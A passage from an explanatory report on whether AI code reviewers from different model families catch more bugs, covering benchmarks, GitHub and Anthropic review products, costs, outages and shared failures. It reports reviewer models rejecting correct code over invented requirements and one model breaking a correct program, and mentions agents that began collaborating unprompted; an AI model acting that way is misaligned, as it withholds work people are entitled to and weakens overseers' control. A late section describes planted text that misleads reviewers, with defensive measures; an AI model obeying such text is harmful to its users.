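*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that, on a hard question, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally bad answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as favouritism.

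A buyer deciding whether to change reviewers may care less about this distinction than researchers do. If an outside model would catch a mistake that the author model misses, changing reviewers helps whatever the cause. But if the author model misses the mistake because the question is hard, an equally able outside model may miss it too. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models with similar errors fits either explanation.

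### Reviewers that reject correct work

Most of these measures reward a reviewer for catching errors, and a reviewer can catch more simply by rejecting more. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using current models and much larger tasks. Ten models wrote changes to real Python projects. The researchers chose 109 faulty changes from each model and paired each one with a correct change by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 changes. They could write and run tests, but did not know which model had written each change.

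The reviewers were right 53% of the time. All four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the faulty changes, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Youden's J, a common measure of how well a test tells two groups apart, is the share of faulty changes rejected minus the share of correct changes rejected. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reviewer, and no model scored above 0.15.

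A team that replaced a Claude reviewer with a GPT one on these tasks would therefore see more changes rejected, both faulty and correct. If it looked only at the faulty ones, it might conclude that the models had different blind spots. An experiment that counts only caught defects can't show whether a reviewer notices different defects or just rejects more changes.

The faulty changes in this test were probably harder to catch than average, since the models that wrote them had already worked through them and submitted them as finished. Stronger models completed more of the requests, but the models tended to fail on the same ones. All ten failed 16% of the 280 sequences of requests on the first attempt, whereas fewer than one such sequence would be expected if their failures were independent. Some of the difficulty may come from the requests, which a language model wrote from the projects'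 tests. However, the researchers checked the requests, and every faulty change had a correct counterpart.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. Some models invent a requirement or insist on handling an extreme case that nobody asked for. Others predict a crash without evidence, or treat slow or untidy code as wrong. These objections can sound reasonable to the model that wrote the code and has to answer them.

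In the contest experiment, the reviewer could change the program itself, so a mistaken objection could break correct code. Claude had written a correct program that kept a sorted list to find the median of a moving window, and GPT-5.5 replaced it with a different design that failed the tests. Same-model review did similar damage on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 removed a check from its own program that was needed for an edge case, and Claude changed how its own correct program handled a boundary.

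### Talked out of the right answer

In a debate, the author decides whether to change its answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) isolates the effect of argument in debates among five agents. It covers 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after thinking again and after seeing the others' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

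Other experiments also find that changing an answer does not reliably improve it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where the debaters were copies of one model, 54%, 50% and 30% of changed answers ended up correct on three data sets.

Weak partners can make this worse. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judge models in groups of three. In 35–40% of cases where copies of one model disagreed at first, wrong arguments persuaded a judge that had been right. The best mixed group scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone. A panel can also fail to help even when its members don't debate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges from seven families with human annotations and found that their combined vote was either barely better than the best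 judge's or worse.

Discussion also removes the disagreement that would have warned a person to look more closely. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judges agreed unanimously on 39.5% of items when they voted separately and on 95.2% after one round of debate. When judges who had seen a clear majority among the others changed their verdicts, 96% of the changes were towards that majority. Much of the switching also happened when judges were asked to look again without seeing the others' votes, but the votes determined which way they switched. Recording each reviewer's findings before any discussion at least keeps the original disagreement for the adjudicator.

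## What deployed review systems report

Companies that run AI review every day see far more cases than any experimenter, and the defects they find are authors' unintentional mistakes. But most of these companies sell the tool they report on. They also tend to change several things at once when they add a second model, so conversation, information and capability confound their results. Experiments have the same problem but usually have more controls.

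### Copilot's critic

Copilot CLI, the terminal version of GitHub Copilot, has a critic called Rubber Duck. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) covers its release in April, when it only used GPT-5.4 to criticise the work of Claude models. In May GitHub added a Claude critic for the work of GPT models and upgraded the critic of Claude's work to GPT-5.5.

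The main agent can ask Rubber Duck for a critique after drafting a plan, after finishing a complicated piece of code, and after writing tests but before running them. It can also ask if it gets stuck in a loop, and the user can ask at any time. GitHub expects the biggest gains at the planning stage, because later work builds on any mistakes in the plan. Rubber Duck assesses the plan or the code and returns a short list of doubtful assumptions, missed details and edge cases. GitHub's announcement does not specify whether Rubber Duck also receives the user's request or the earlier conversation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a fresh context from that of a different model.

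In one of GitHub's examples, from the forum software NodeBB, the agent's new code no longer wrote a stored value that three other files still read, which would have broken email confirmation without any error message. In another project, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, so every search lost three of its four filter categories. Code with mistakes like these runs without crashing, and a test suite catches them only if it includes tests for them.

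GitHub evaluated the critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large coding problems from open-source projects. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, Sonnet with a GPT-5.4 critic, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The headline figure of 74.7% is a share of the gap between the two Claude models:

share of gap closed = (Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone)

If Opus solves 4 percentage points more of the problems than Sonnet, the critic adds 3 points to Sonnet's score. If the gap is 10 points, it adds 7.5. GitHub also reports that Sonnet with the critic scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span at least three files and normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If Sonnet alone scored 40%, a gain of 3.8 points would bring it to 43.8%, but a relative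 gain of 3.8% would bring it to only about 41.5%.

GitHub did not report results with a second Sonnet or an Opus model as the critic, or a score for GPT-5.4 working alone. The improvement could therefore come from any second review, from GPT-5.4 being good at these problems, or from the difference in training that GitHub credits. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that many tasks in the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, which makes differences of a few points harder to interpret.

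GitHub also has a commercial reason to favour mixed models. A Copilot subscription gives access to models from several companies, which is an advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tools only if customers want models from more than one company.

### Three levels of review

Rubber Duck helps an agent while it works. Copilot code review runs later, when a developer opens a pull request (a request to merge a finished change into the shared code). GitHub has rebuilt this product so that several reviewers read each change separately and Copilot combines their findings into one review.

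*깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a report for the Korean news site Wikitree, explains GitHub's reasoning. If one reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a bug, at least one of two independent runs spots it 84% of the time, and at least one of three spots it 94% of the time. GitHub adds that more runs of the same model help less after the third, because the model misses some bugs every time. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, even the second run helps less than this if some bugs are harder to spot than others. If half the bugs are easy and half are hard, a reviewer that spots each easy bug 90% of the time and each hard bug 30% of the time averages 60%, but two runs catch only 75% of the bugs and three catch 83%.

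The product has three levels. The table combines model details from 송 with results from Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*.

| Level | Reviewers | Who combines the findings | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna | a vote | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
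| Max | eight reviewers across three models | an additional AI reviewer | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Max differs from Balanced in the number of reviewers as well as the mix of models, so the 6 extra points don't measure the benefit of mixing alone. GitHub also tested them on different code. It tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company, but Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. Max caught more issues than Balanced but had a higher proportion of false alarms. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%.

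Lite and Balanced use only OpenAI models, so they provide cross-platform review for a pull request written by Claude but not for one written by a GPT model. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a release note of 17 November, confirms that Balanced is the default. GitHub's earlier *Copilot code review* (2026), of 6 November, describes Balanced as using "three reviewer models", which according to 송 are three runs of one model. The earlier note adds that Copilot can switch to another eligible model when the preferred one is unavailable, so customers may not always get the pairing they rely on.

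According to 송, GitHub picks the best-performing complementary combination for each price range. If its search for the two cheaper levels included mixtures with Claude, it found none worth choosing. The reason may have been speed, supply or the price of the other models, but GitHub's most widely used settings provide little evidence in favor of mixing model families.

Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes an earlier live trial of Lite, in which GitHub replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs. Recall rose by 13.6% relative to the old reviewer, which would take a catch rate of 50% to about 57%. The share of comments that led to code changes, as judged by an AI model, rose by 8%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. GitHub apparently got better results from several cheaper runs than from one expensive one. If the trial used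 four runs, as Lite does now, each cost less than a quarter of what the old review did.

Live recall is an indirect measure, because nobody has a list of all the defects in a new pull request. GitHub infers it from how much human review a change still needs after the AI review. A defect that both the AI and the human reviewers miss counts against neither, at least until it causes trouble.

### Votes and an adjudicator

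Copilot's levels also differ in how they deal with false alarms. Lite groups reports of the same issue and publishes a comment only if enough reviewers raised it. In GitHub's example, three reviewers read a change to a product cache.

| Finding | Reviewers who raised it | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives the expiry time in seconds, but the cache expects milliseconds | 3 | yes |
| The cache keeps old data after a product is renamed | 2 | yes |
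| The program crashes if a product does not exist | 1 | no |

If the system publishes every finding, it includes the false alarm. Requiring two votes removes the false alarm and keeps the reports of both bugs, but requiring three removes one of those reports as well. The right threshold depends on the pull request, and the system has to set it without knowing which findings are correct.

The adjudicator in Balanced and Max can look for evidence instead. In the example, a file outside the change already handles missing products, so an adjudicator that opens the file can discard the third finding for a good reason. It would also keep a real bug that only one reviewer had raised. GitHub reports that this method produced better findings in its experiments but took more time and money.

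Voting works poorly with a mixed panel. Suppose two GPT reviewers and two Claude reviewers read a change, and only the Claude models can recognise a certain bug. The bug gets at most two of the four votes, so a threshold of three removes it. An adjudicator avoids this problem only if it can recognise the bug once a reviewer has pointed it out. In Balanced, the adjudicator comes from the same family as the reviewers, so it may accept their mistaken objections more easily than an outside model would.

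### Two families at the same price

GitHub's most useful result comes from a test at a fixed budget. Help Net Security reports that, at $3 per review, the best set-up with one model caught 61.3% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for code reviewers, while a set-up that combined GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. Because the budgets were equal, extra spending does not explain the difference. Using the best single-model set-up also makes this a much stronger comparison than one review against two.

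Out of 100 critical bugs, the mixture would find about five more than the single-model set-up and would still miss 34. The gain is similar to that in Song's experiment, where a Claude and GPT-5.4 pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by four points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

As 송 explains, the set-ups that GitHub allowed to mix models include those that use only one, so the best of them can never score lower than the best single-model set-up. Only the size of the gap between the two is informative, and the search may have inflated it, because trying more set-ups on the same changes gives more chances for one to score well by luck. Choosing the best set-ups on half of the changes and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage.

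The reliability of the 4.9-point gap also depends on how many critical bugs the benchmark contains. Suppose it contains 200, so that the gap is about ten bugs. If the mixture caught 25 bugs that the single-model set-up missed, and missed 15 that the single-model set-up caught, the difference of ten would have a standard error of about six, so two equally good set-ups could fairly easily produce a gap that size by chance. The result would be firmer with several runs per change, or if the set-ups disagreed on far fewer bugs.

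*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents its benchmark as a representative set of GitHub pull requests. The set contains 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages, with extra weight on medium and large changes. According to Help Net Security, GitHub built the answer key by collecting possible defects from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each finding against a common set of rules.

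Models contributed to the key along with tools and people. The key omits any defect that all of them overlooked, so the real catch rates are probably lower than the published ones. The more of the key that came from Copilot, the more credit Copilot's models get for finding the same defects again. If both GPT and Claude models contributed, a mixed pair benefits from both sets of entries. If only GPT models did, the mixed pair is at a disadvantage, and the true gain could be larger than 4.9 points.

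A single AI judge scores every reviewer on ReviewBench by checking whether each comment describes a defect listed in the answer key. This is easier than deciding whether the code is wrong, but the judge may still be more likely to accept comments worded like its own. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so part of the gap may come from one set-up making more comments.

The test compares reviewers but does not sort the pull requests by who wrote them, so it supports using reviewers from two families more directly than using an outside model to check a particular author. A company whose code all comes from Claude might get a larger or smaller gain from adding a GPT reviewer. The models also keep changing. Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* reports that a successor to GPT-6.1 Sol reached Copilot in mid-November, with better results in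 GitHub's initial code review tests.

### Anthropic's all-Claude process

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how its Claude Code team reviews changes, and the AI reviewers are all Claude. The Japanese technology site @IT summarises the process. Claude writes about 90% of the code and runs the tests and the build, then a second agent reads the change in a new context. After the pull request opens, several agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

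Another model then sorts the change by risk. A correction to the documentation can be merged without human approval, an ordinary product change needs approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs approval from two. Anthropic's employees use new features before customers do, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without releasing a new version.

Between June and September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen, but by less than the number of merges. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

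Claude's reviews are only one possible reason for this. The models may have improved over the summer, and a larger number of small, safe changes would alone lower the reverted share. Teams can also switch off a feature instead of reverting a change. Many of the checks in the process also do not depend on a model's opinion. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that results get two to three times better when Claude can verify its own work. Running a test gives Claude information that rereading the code does not, whichever company's model rereads it.

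The figures suggest that review within one model family has some value, because a team that relies on it can keep its reverts under control. They don't show what a second provider would add, since Anthropic did not report trying one. Anthropic already has suitable material for testing this. The team collects changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, has engineers confirm the bug in each, and runs its reviewer on the collection every day. It also uses the collection to score every change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model.

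Anthropic sells this kind of review and has no commercial reason to recommend a rival's model. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the company cited the same fall in reverts when it launched Claude Ship in November. One Claude Ship agent reviews pull requests, another fixes the problems, and a third can approve changes that the customer's policy allows. The fixing agent also responds to comments from other review tools, so a customer can add a reviewer from a different company. Anthropic advises most customers to begin using the approval agent in a mode where Claude only observes.

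### What developers find in their own work

Developers who use several models have less to sell, but they keep rougher records. paddo went through five weeks of logs and found 51 cases where Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it reported a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and a second let one user read another's files.

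These are counts of reviews, not changes. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. paddo adds that Claude reviewed at a medium effort setting, that some bugs entered the code between the two reviews, and that a small model did the counting, with spot checks by hand.

The log has no second review by Claude, so it cannot show that a different model was needed. A reviewer that misses a bug once may catch it the next time. Anthropic saw this on an internal pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in one night. According to @IT, about 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so Claude was finding old bugs a few at a time. A second Claude review of paddo's changes would probably have found some of the same serious bugs, but how many is unknown.

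Some evidence supports paddo's explanation. In Song's experiment, adding a GPT-5.4 review to a Claude review found more errors than adding a second Claude review, although GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer of that material. paddo's replays of old changes also support it, but they test how a model writes code, not how it reviews code. paddo has never scored the reviewers against each other and admits not knowing whether Grok adds anything to Codex.

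Lawson's *Using AI to write better code more slowly* describes a similar routine that uses a Claude sub-agent, Codex and Cursor's review tool Bugbot. The main Claude agent must wait for all three reports before investigating the code itself, because Lawson found that the first report tended to influence it. It then checks the findings and writes a summary. Lawson says the routine always finds many bugs, with close to zero false alarms, but he gives no counts and did not compare it with three runs of one model.

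A reader of his post, Graham Wheeler, reports good results from a panel whose reviewers take different roles, such as architect and test engineer, instead of running on different models. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that also assigns reviewers different roles. Up to seven agents check a change for security, performance, documentation and other concerns, and a coordinator removes duplicates and judges how serious each finding is. Cloudflare has run the system on tens of thousands of changes and praises its accuracy, but the company has an interest in the result because the system sends its requests through Cloudflare's AI Gateway product.

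Giving reviewers different instructions can also make them look at different things, and it doesn't require a second provider. But it can't help with a bug that the model fails to recognise under any instructions. None of these accounts compares using different instructions with using different models, so users' satisfaction with either method is weak evidence that it is the better one.

### Cost and delay

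A Max review in Copilot costs about 42 times as much as a Lite review and takes three times as long. Whether the higher levels are worth it depends on how many defects a change contains. If the average pull request has two, then on GitHub's estimates, going from Lite to Balanced catches 0.08 more defects per review for another $0.99, or one more for every $12. Going from Balanced to Max catches 0.12 more for another $6.72, or one for every $56. That is a small price for catching a defect that would double a customer's refund, but a high one for catching a misleading comment. These figures are rough because they use median costs and compare different sets of pull requests.

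GitHub's $3 test is priced between Balanced and Max. At that price, mixing the two families does not raise the cost of each review, so even a gain smaller than 4.9 points would be worthwhile for a customer who can already use both. The argument is weaker for a team that would have to add a second review to the one it already pays for.

Anthropic's review of a single change cost $15 to $25 on average when the company introduced the tool in March, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026). The price rises with the size of the change and the number of findings to verify. Using several agents is therefore expensive even with one provider. A buyer who compares a basic same-family review with an elaborate mixed panel will attribute to diversity some of the benefit of spending more.

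Wrong findings also waste time, but the published rates are hard to compare. Anthropic reported in March that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, which would not include wrong findings they ignored without marking. GitHub's 75% for Balanced means that a quarter of the comments did not point to a real issue, about the same share as in paddo's log. The gap between 1% and 25% probably comes more from how people counted than from differences between the reviewers.

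Repeated rounds add further delay, especially when the author is an agent that acts on every minor comment. After its night of 50 rounds, the Claude Code team changed its rules for repeat reviews. @IT reports that the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. paddo had no limit on rounds, and the reviewers kept finding more refund bugs in the largest pull request. Some of those bugs may have come from the previous round's repairs.

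Lawson is happy to wait 20 minutes for a review and does not claim to work faster. The reviewers often find old bugs unrelated to the change, and he stops to fix them. If they find too many critical problems, he abandons the pull request because the whole approach was wrong.

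## Failures that a change of platform does not remove

Lawson's reviewers can expose a wrong approach only if the material he gives them contains the evidence. When a team sends a review to another provider, the request, the cited documents, the tests and sometimes the network stay the same. A fault in any of these can cause both reviewers to fail, even if their own mistakes are independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

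### A wrong requirement

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more after discounts, but an employee mistakenly writes "before discounts" in the ticket (the written request for a change). Claude writes the code and adds tests for baskets of €49.99 and €50.00, which pass.

A GPT reviewer receives the ticket, the diff and the test results. It checks the boundary at €50 and approves the change. A Gemini reviewer also tests a €60 basket with a €15 voucher. The code grants free delivery, as the ticket requires, so Gemini approves too. The customer pays €45 for the goods and nothing for delivery, which is against the shop's policy. Gemini tested the case that goes wrong and applied the ticket's rule correctly, but that rule conflicts with the policy. Hiding the ticket from one reviewer would hardly help, because that reviewer would have to guess the policy.

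If a research report takes a wrong figure from a web page, two reviewers that compare the report with the page will both confirm the figure, even if they run on different platforms. Similarly, some test programs report success when they find no tests to run, which falsely reassures every reviewer that receives only the word "passed".

The same bad input can also break different software in different ways. Cloudflare (2025) describes a case from November 2025, when it was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each web request, to a new one. Both versions read a file of traits that a machine-learning model uses to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. After a change to database permissions, the query that built the file began returning duplicate rows, and the file grew past the limit of 200 traits. The new proxy crashed and returned errors.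 The old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors.

Having two versions of its proxy helped Cloudflare a little during the outage. Engineers moved two internal services to the older version because the fault did less damage there. But the problem ended only once a correct file was in place, and the company now plans to check the files it generates itself as strictly as files from users.

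For code review, the equivalent is to have someone who knows the policy check the requirement before any model reads it. If the employee had asked the finance team what a customer with a €60 basket and a €15 voucher pays for delivery, the answer would probably have revealed the mistake before Claude wrote any code. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also depended on a common specification, which later turned out to be ambiguous. For a factual claim, the reviewer needs a second source that does not copy the first.

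### What the models learned in common

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned it from the same pages. Suppose a popular forum answer recommends an unsafe setting and hundreds of other sites copy it. Two developers train models on those pages, and both models learn to use the setting. When one model writes it into a program, the other model checks the program and accepts the setting as normal practice.

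Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, creates a more direct link. The student model learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers unless someone filters the mistakes out. In 2025, DeepSeek openly trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on text from its own R1 model. A buyer who paired one of these Qwen versions with one of the Llama versions would have models from two families that had learned from the same teacher.

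Similar tuning is a third possible link. After initial training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. If every company rewards the same kind of answer, the models may grow more alike. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports on research into models that converge on similar expressions, such as the metaphor "time is a river", and says that combining several models may add little diversity if they are already alike. However, models that use the same metaphor can still notice different bugs.

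The evidence for these links is uneven.

| Possible link | What developers have stated or researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web data | Large developers disclose little about their training data | That a particular shared mistake comes from shared pages |
| Distillation | DeepSeek states it for its versions of Qwen and Llama | That it explains similarities between models whose developers have not reported it |
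| Similar tuning | Researchers have found similar outputs from different models | That tuning is the cause, or that it makes reviewers miss the same defects |

Gradient Institute published a report on the danger of a monoculture in mid-2025, when it considered the danger largely theoretical. It now cites measured error correlations as confirmation. But hard questions and wrong answer keys can also produce those correlations, so they don't identify the cause.

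A buyer can reduce the risk without settling the cause. Running the program, checking it with a compiler or comparing it with the official documentation brings in information that doesn't depend on either model's training. A specialist who has seen the unsafe setting cause trouble can also provide such information. These checks can miss errors too, but one popular forum answer is unlikely to have caused all their gaps.

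### Outages that reach both providers

The Cloudflare fault also affected AI services, though less widely than the headlines suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) named ChatGPT and OpenAI's video service Sora as affected, mentioned reports of problems at Claude, and put the downtime at about five and a half hours. OpenAI's own report (2025) describes errors on its websites, including ChatGPT's, for a little over three hours, while its API and mobile apps kept working. Anthropic's status entry, which IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) reproduces, lists only the claude.ai website as affected, for about three hours.

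OpenAI blames an outside networking provider and Anthropic a third-party vendor, but neither names Cloudflare, and Cloudflare names no AI service in its own report. The connection is still very likely, because OpenAI's sites began to recover ten minutes after Cloudflare had distributed a correct file. Anyone who was copying code from ChatGPT's website to Claude's for review probably lost access to both, though going by the companies' reports, a program that called the two models through their APIs would have kept working.

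The outages of 3 September 2026 were a deeper failure. The table combines details from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Provider | What failed | Pacific time | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
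| Anthropic | Claude's website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | 6:23 to 9:16 | an infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's website, apps and two US APIs | 6:30 to about 10:00 | an outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17, then a second period of errors | a routing error, for the first period |

A team that used Claude to write code and Grok to review it could have lost access to both for nearly three hours, even through the APIs. With Codex as the reviewer instead, there was also a period when neither tool was reliable. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had trouble, which it blamed on the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

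Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Anthropic had agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologised for the outage to "compute partners" without naming them. But neither company has confirmed that the Memphis fault caused Claude's problems, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause for all three outages. ITPro reports that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had no downtime and that Cloudflare was working normally.

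Systems can also fail at the same time by coincidence. During Cloudflare's outage, its status page went down too, although it ran entirely on another company's systems. Some engineers therefore suspected an attack on both, but the failures were unrelated.

Some users suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI did not mention this when it stated the cause, but any popular fallback carries this risk. If many customers plan to switch to the same provider during an outage, that provider gets its heaviest load just when the first one fails.

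For a backup, different hosting matters more than a different model. Running Claude through Amazon as well as Anthropic may protect a team from an outage better than adding a GPT model that depends on the same network provider. To choose well, a customer has to know which clouds, data centres and login services each provider relies on, and providers don't always disclose this. In July 2026, OpenAI had errors in 12 API components and four Codex components. BTW Media reports that OpenAI was working on the problem with an infrastructure provider it had not named.

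The customer's own software can also make both reviewers fail in the same way. Suppose a harness sends both reviewers only the first 2,000 lines of a 3,000-line change. Neither can find a bug on line 2,500, and both may approve the change. Xu and Chen's review software once recorded reviews as complete when only 1% of the text had arrived. The harness can detect missing text by comparing the length and checksum (a short code calculated from the text) of what each reviewer received with those of the original change.

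### A different model from the one requested

Many customers reach their models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can covertly answer with a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. It may do this to save money or because the requested model is overloaded. The substitute is typically cheaper, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), and can be an older release, a smaller relative or a model from another family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements that found silent downgrades and model switches, and distinguishes switching the model for every request from switching it for only some.

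Substitution can remove the benefit of cross-platform review without any visible error. Take the earlier example, in which the author model misses 80 of its own 100 errors in a fresh session and a model from another provider misses 50. If the gateway secretly sends all the reviews to the author model, 80 errors get through. If it sends a fifth of the reviews to the author model, the expected number is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. A customer would struggle to notice the increase from 50 to 56, since the number of misses in 100 errors can easily vary by five or more by chance.

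Outsiders have trouble proving that a provider has substituted a different model because they see only the text that comes back. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings and system instructions, so an unusual answer may be legitimate. A dishonest provider can recognise test questions and use the right model only for those. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass as another in such tests.

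*API-TAIL* addresses part of this problem with a method that allows for legitimate differences in settings. However, the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to run the model and calculate how likely it was to produce each answer. Customers can get the weights of an open model such as Qwen, but not those of GPT or Claude.

The simplest protection is to buy the review directly from the model's developer, without a gateway. The developer can still change the model or its settings, but has less reason to send the request to a rival's model. A team that needs a gateway can turn off automatic fallback where the service allows it and record the model name returned with each answer. The name helps the team notice an honest fallback, such as the one GitHub discloses for Copilot code review, but a dishonest gateway can return a false name.

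### When no review arrives

A reviewer may also return nothing because the provider is down, the account has reached its limit or the provider has withdrawn the model. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about online services, recorded 6 days of high disruption to AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover several services, so any one reviewer was probably disrupted on far fewer days.

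The damage depends on what the surrounding software does when a check returns no answer. During Cloudflare's outage, its login product, Access, showed an error page to everyone whose login check failed and let none of them through. Its email filter kept delivering messages, although it had lost a source of information about senders and some of its checks for new web domains had stopped running. Cloudflare observed no critical harm to customers from this. The old proxy gave all traffic a score of zero in place of a real score, and customers' rules treated the zero as a sign of a bot.

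Code review can go wrong in the same three ways. The software can block the change, let it through unreviewed, or treat an empty reply as a verdict. Letting changes through is tempting because work can continue during an outage. A program that checks only for objections will also do this by accident, because a crashed reviewer raises none.

Suppose defects arrive at a steady rate and two reviewers each miss 20% of them, independently. Each reviewer is unavailable 5% of the time, and the software counts a missing review as a pass.

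| Availability | Defects that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers always available | 4 |
| Each unavailable 5% of the time, independently | 5.8 |
| Both unavailable during the same 5% | 8.8 |

In the last row, 5 defects pass unreviewed during the shared outages, and the reviewers miss another 3.8 the rest of the time. A third reviewer on the same infrastructure would cut the 3.8 to less than 1 but would not reduce the 5.

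The software therefore needs a separate result for "not reviewed", and should approve a change only after a complete reply that refers to the right version of the code. Risky changes can wait for the reviewer or go to a person. A team may reasonably let a spelling correction through if it lists the change for later review. Cloudflare similarly went back over messages that another part of its email filter had failed to move.

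### Text written to mislead a reviewer

The failures described so far are accidental, but someone can also plant text in a document or a code change to make a model ignore a problem or act against its user's wishes. Two reviewers that read the same file both read the planted text, even if they come from different providers. Gradient Institute warns that a single hostile prompt can make all the agents in a system fail at once, but it gives no figure for how often text that misleads one model also misleads another.

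Even with a reliable average, a buyer could not judge how safe a pair of reviewers is, because an attacker chooses the text and can try again. Suppose a hostile text misleads each of two reviewers 10% of the time. It misleads both 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 5% of the time if the second fails in half the cases where the first does.

| Number of different texts tried | Chance that one misleads both, independent reviewers | Chance that one misleads both, partly shared weakness |
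|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

A second reviewer makes each attempt much less likely to work, especially if the two models have different weaknesses. But an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get past even independent reviewers. This is true even if the attacker learns nothing from refusals, and one who does learn from them would need fewer attempts.

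The team can make the outcome depend less on what the models conclude from the text. A rule can require a person's approval for any change to login or payment code, whatever the models recommend. Models with read-only access cannot merge a change or send data elsewhere, even if a text misleads them. Blocking a contributor after a few suspicious submissions limits the number of attempts. None of these measures requires knowing in advance which texts will mislead which models.

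Models that make independent mistakes may still work together. Gradient Institute reports that agents in AI laboratories, each meant to work alone, found one another and began collaborating without being explicitly told to.

### The adjudicator's veto

If the adjudicator throws out a correct finding that only one reviewer made, the team has paid for a second opinion and lost it.

In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found another 29. If a Claude adjudicator had upheld only the errors Claude had found as a reviewer, the final list would have contained just those 56. If it had also recognised half of GPT-5.4's 29 once it saw them described, the list would have contained about 70.

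Real adjudicators probably accept some such findings and reject others. It helps if they can open other files for evidence, as the adjudicator in Copilot's more expensive reviews can. But Gradient Institute warns that judges that share the biases of the model they assess can let its systematic errors through or reinforce them.

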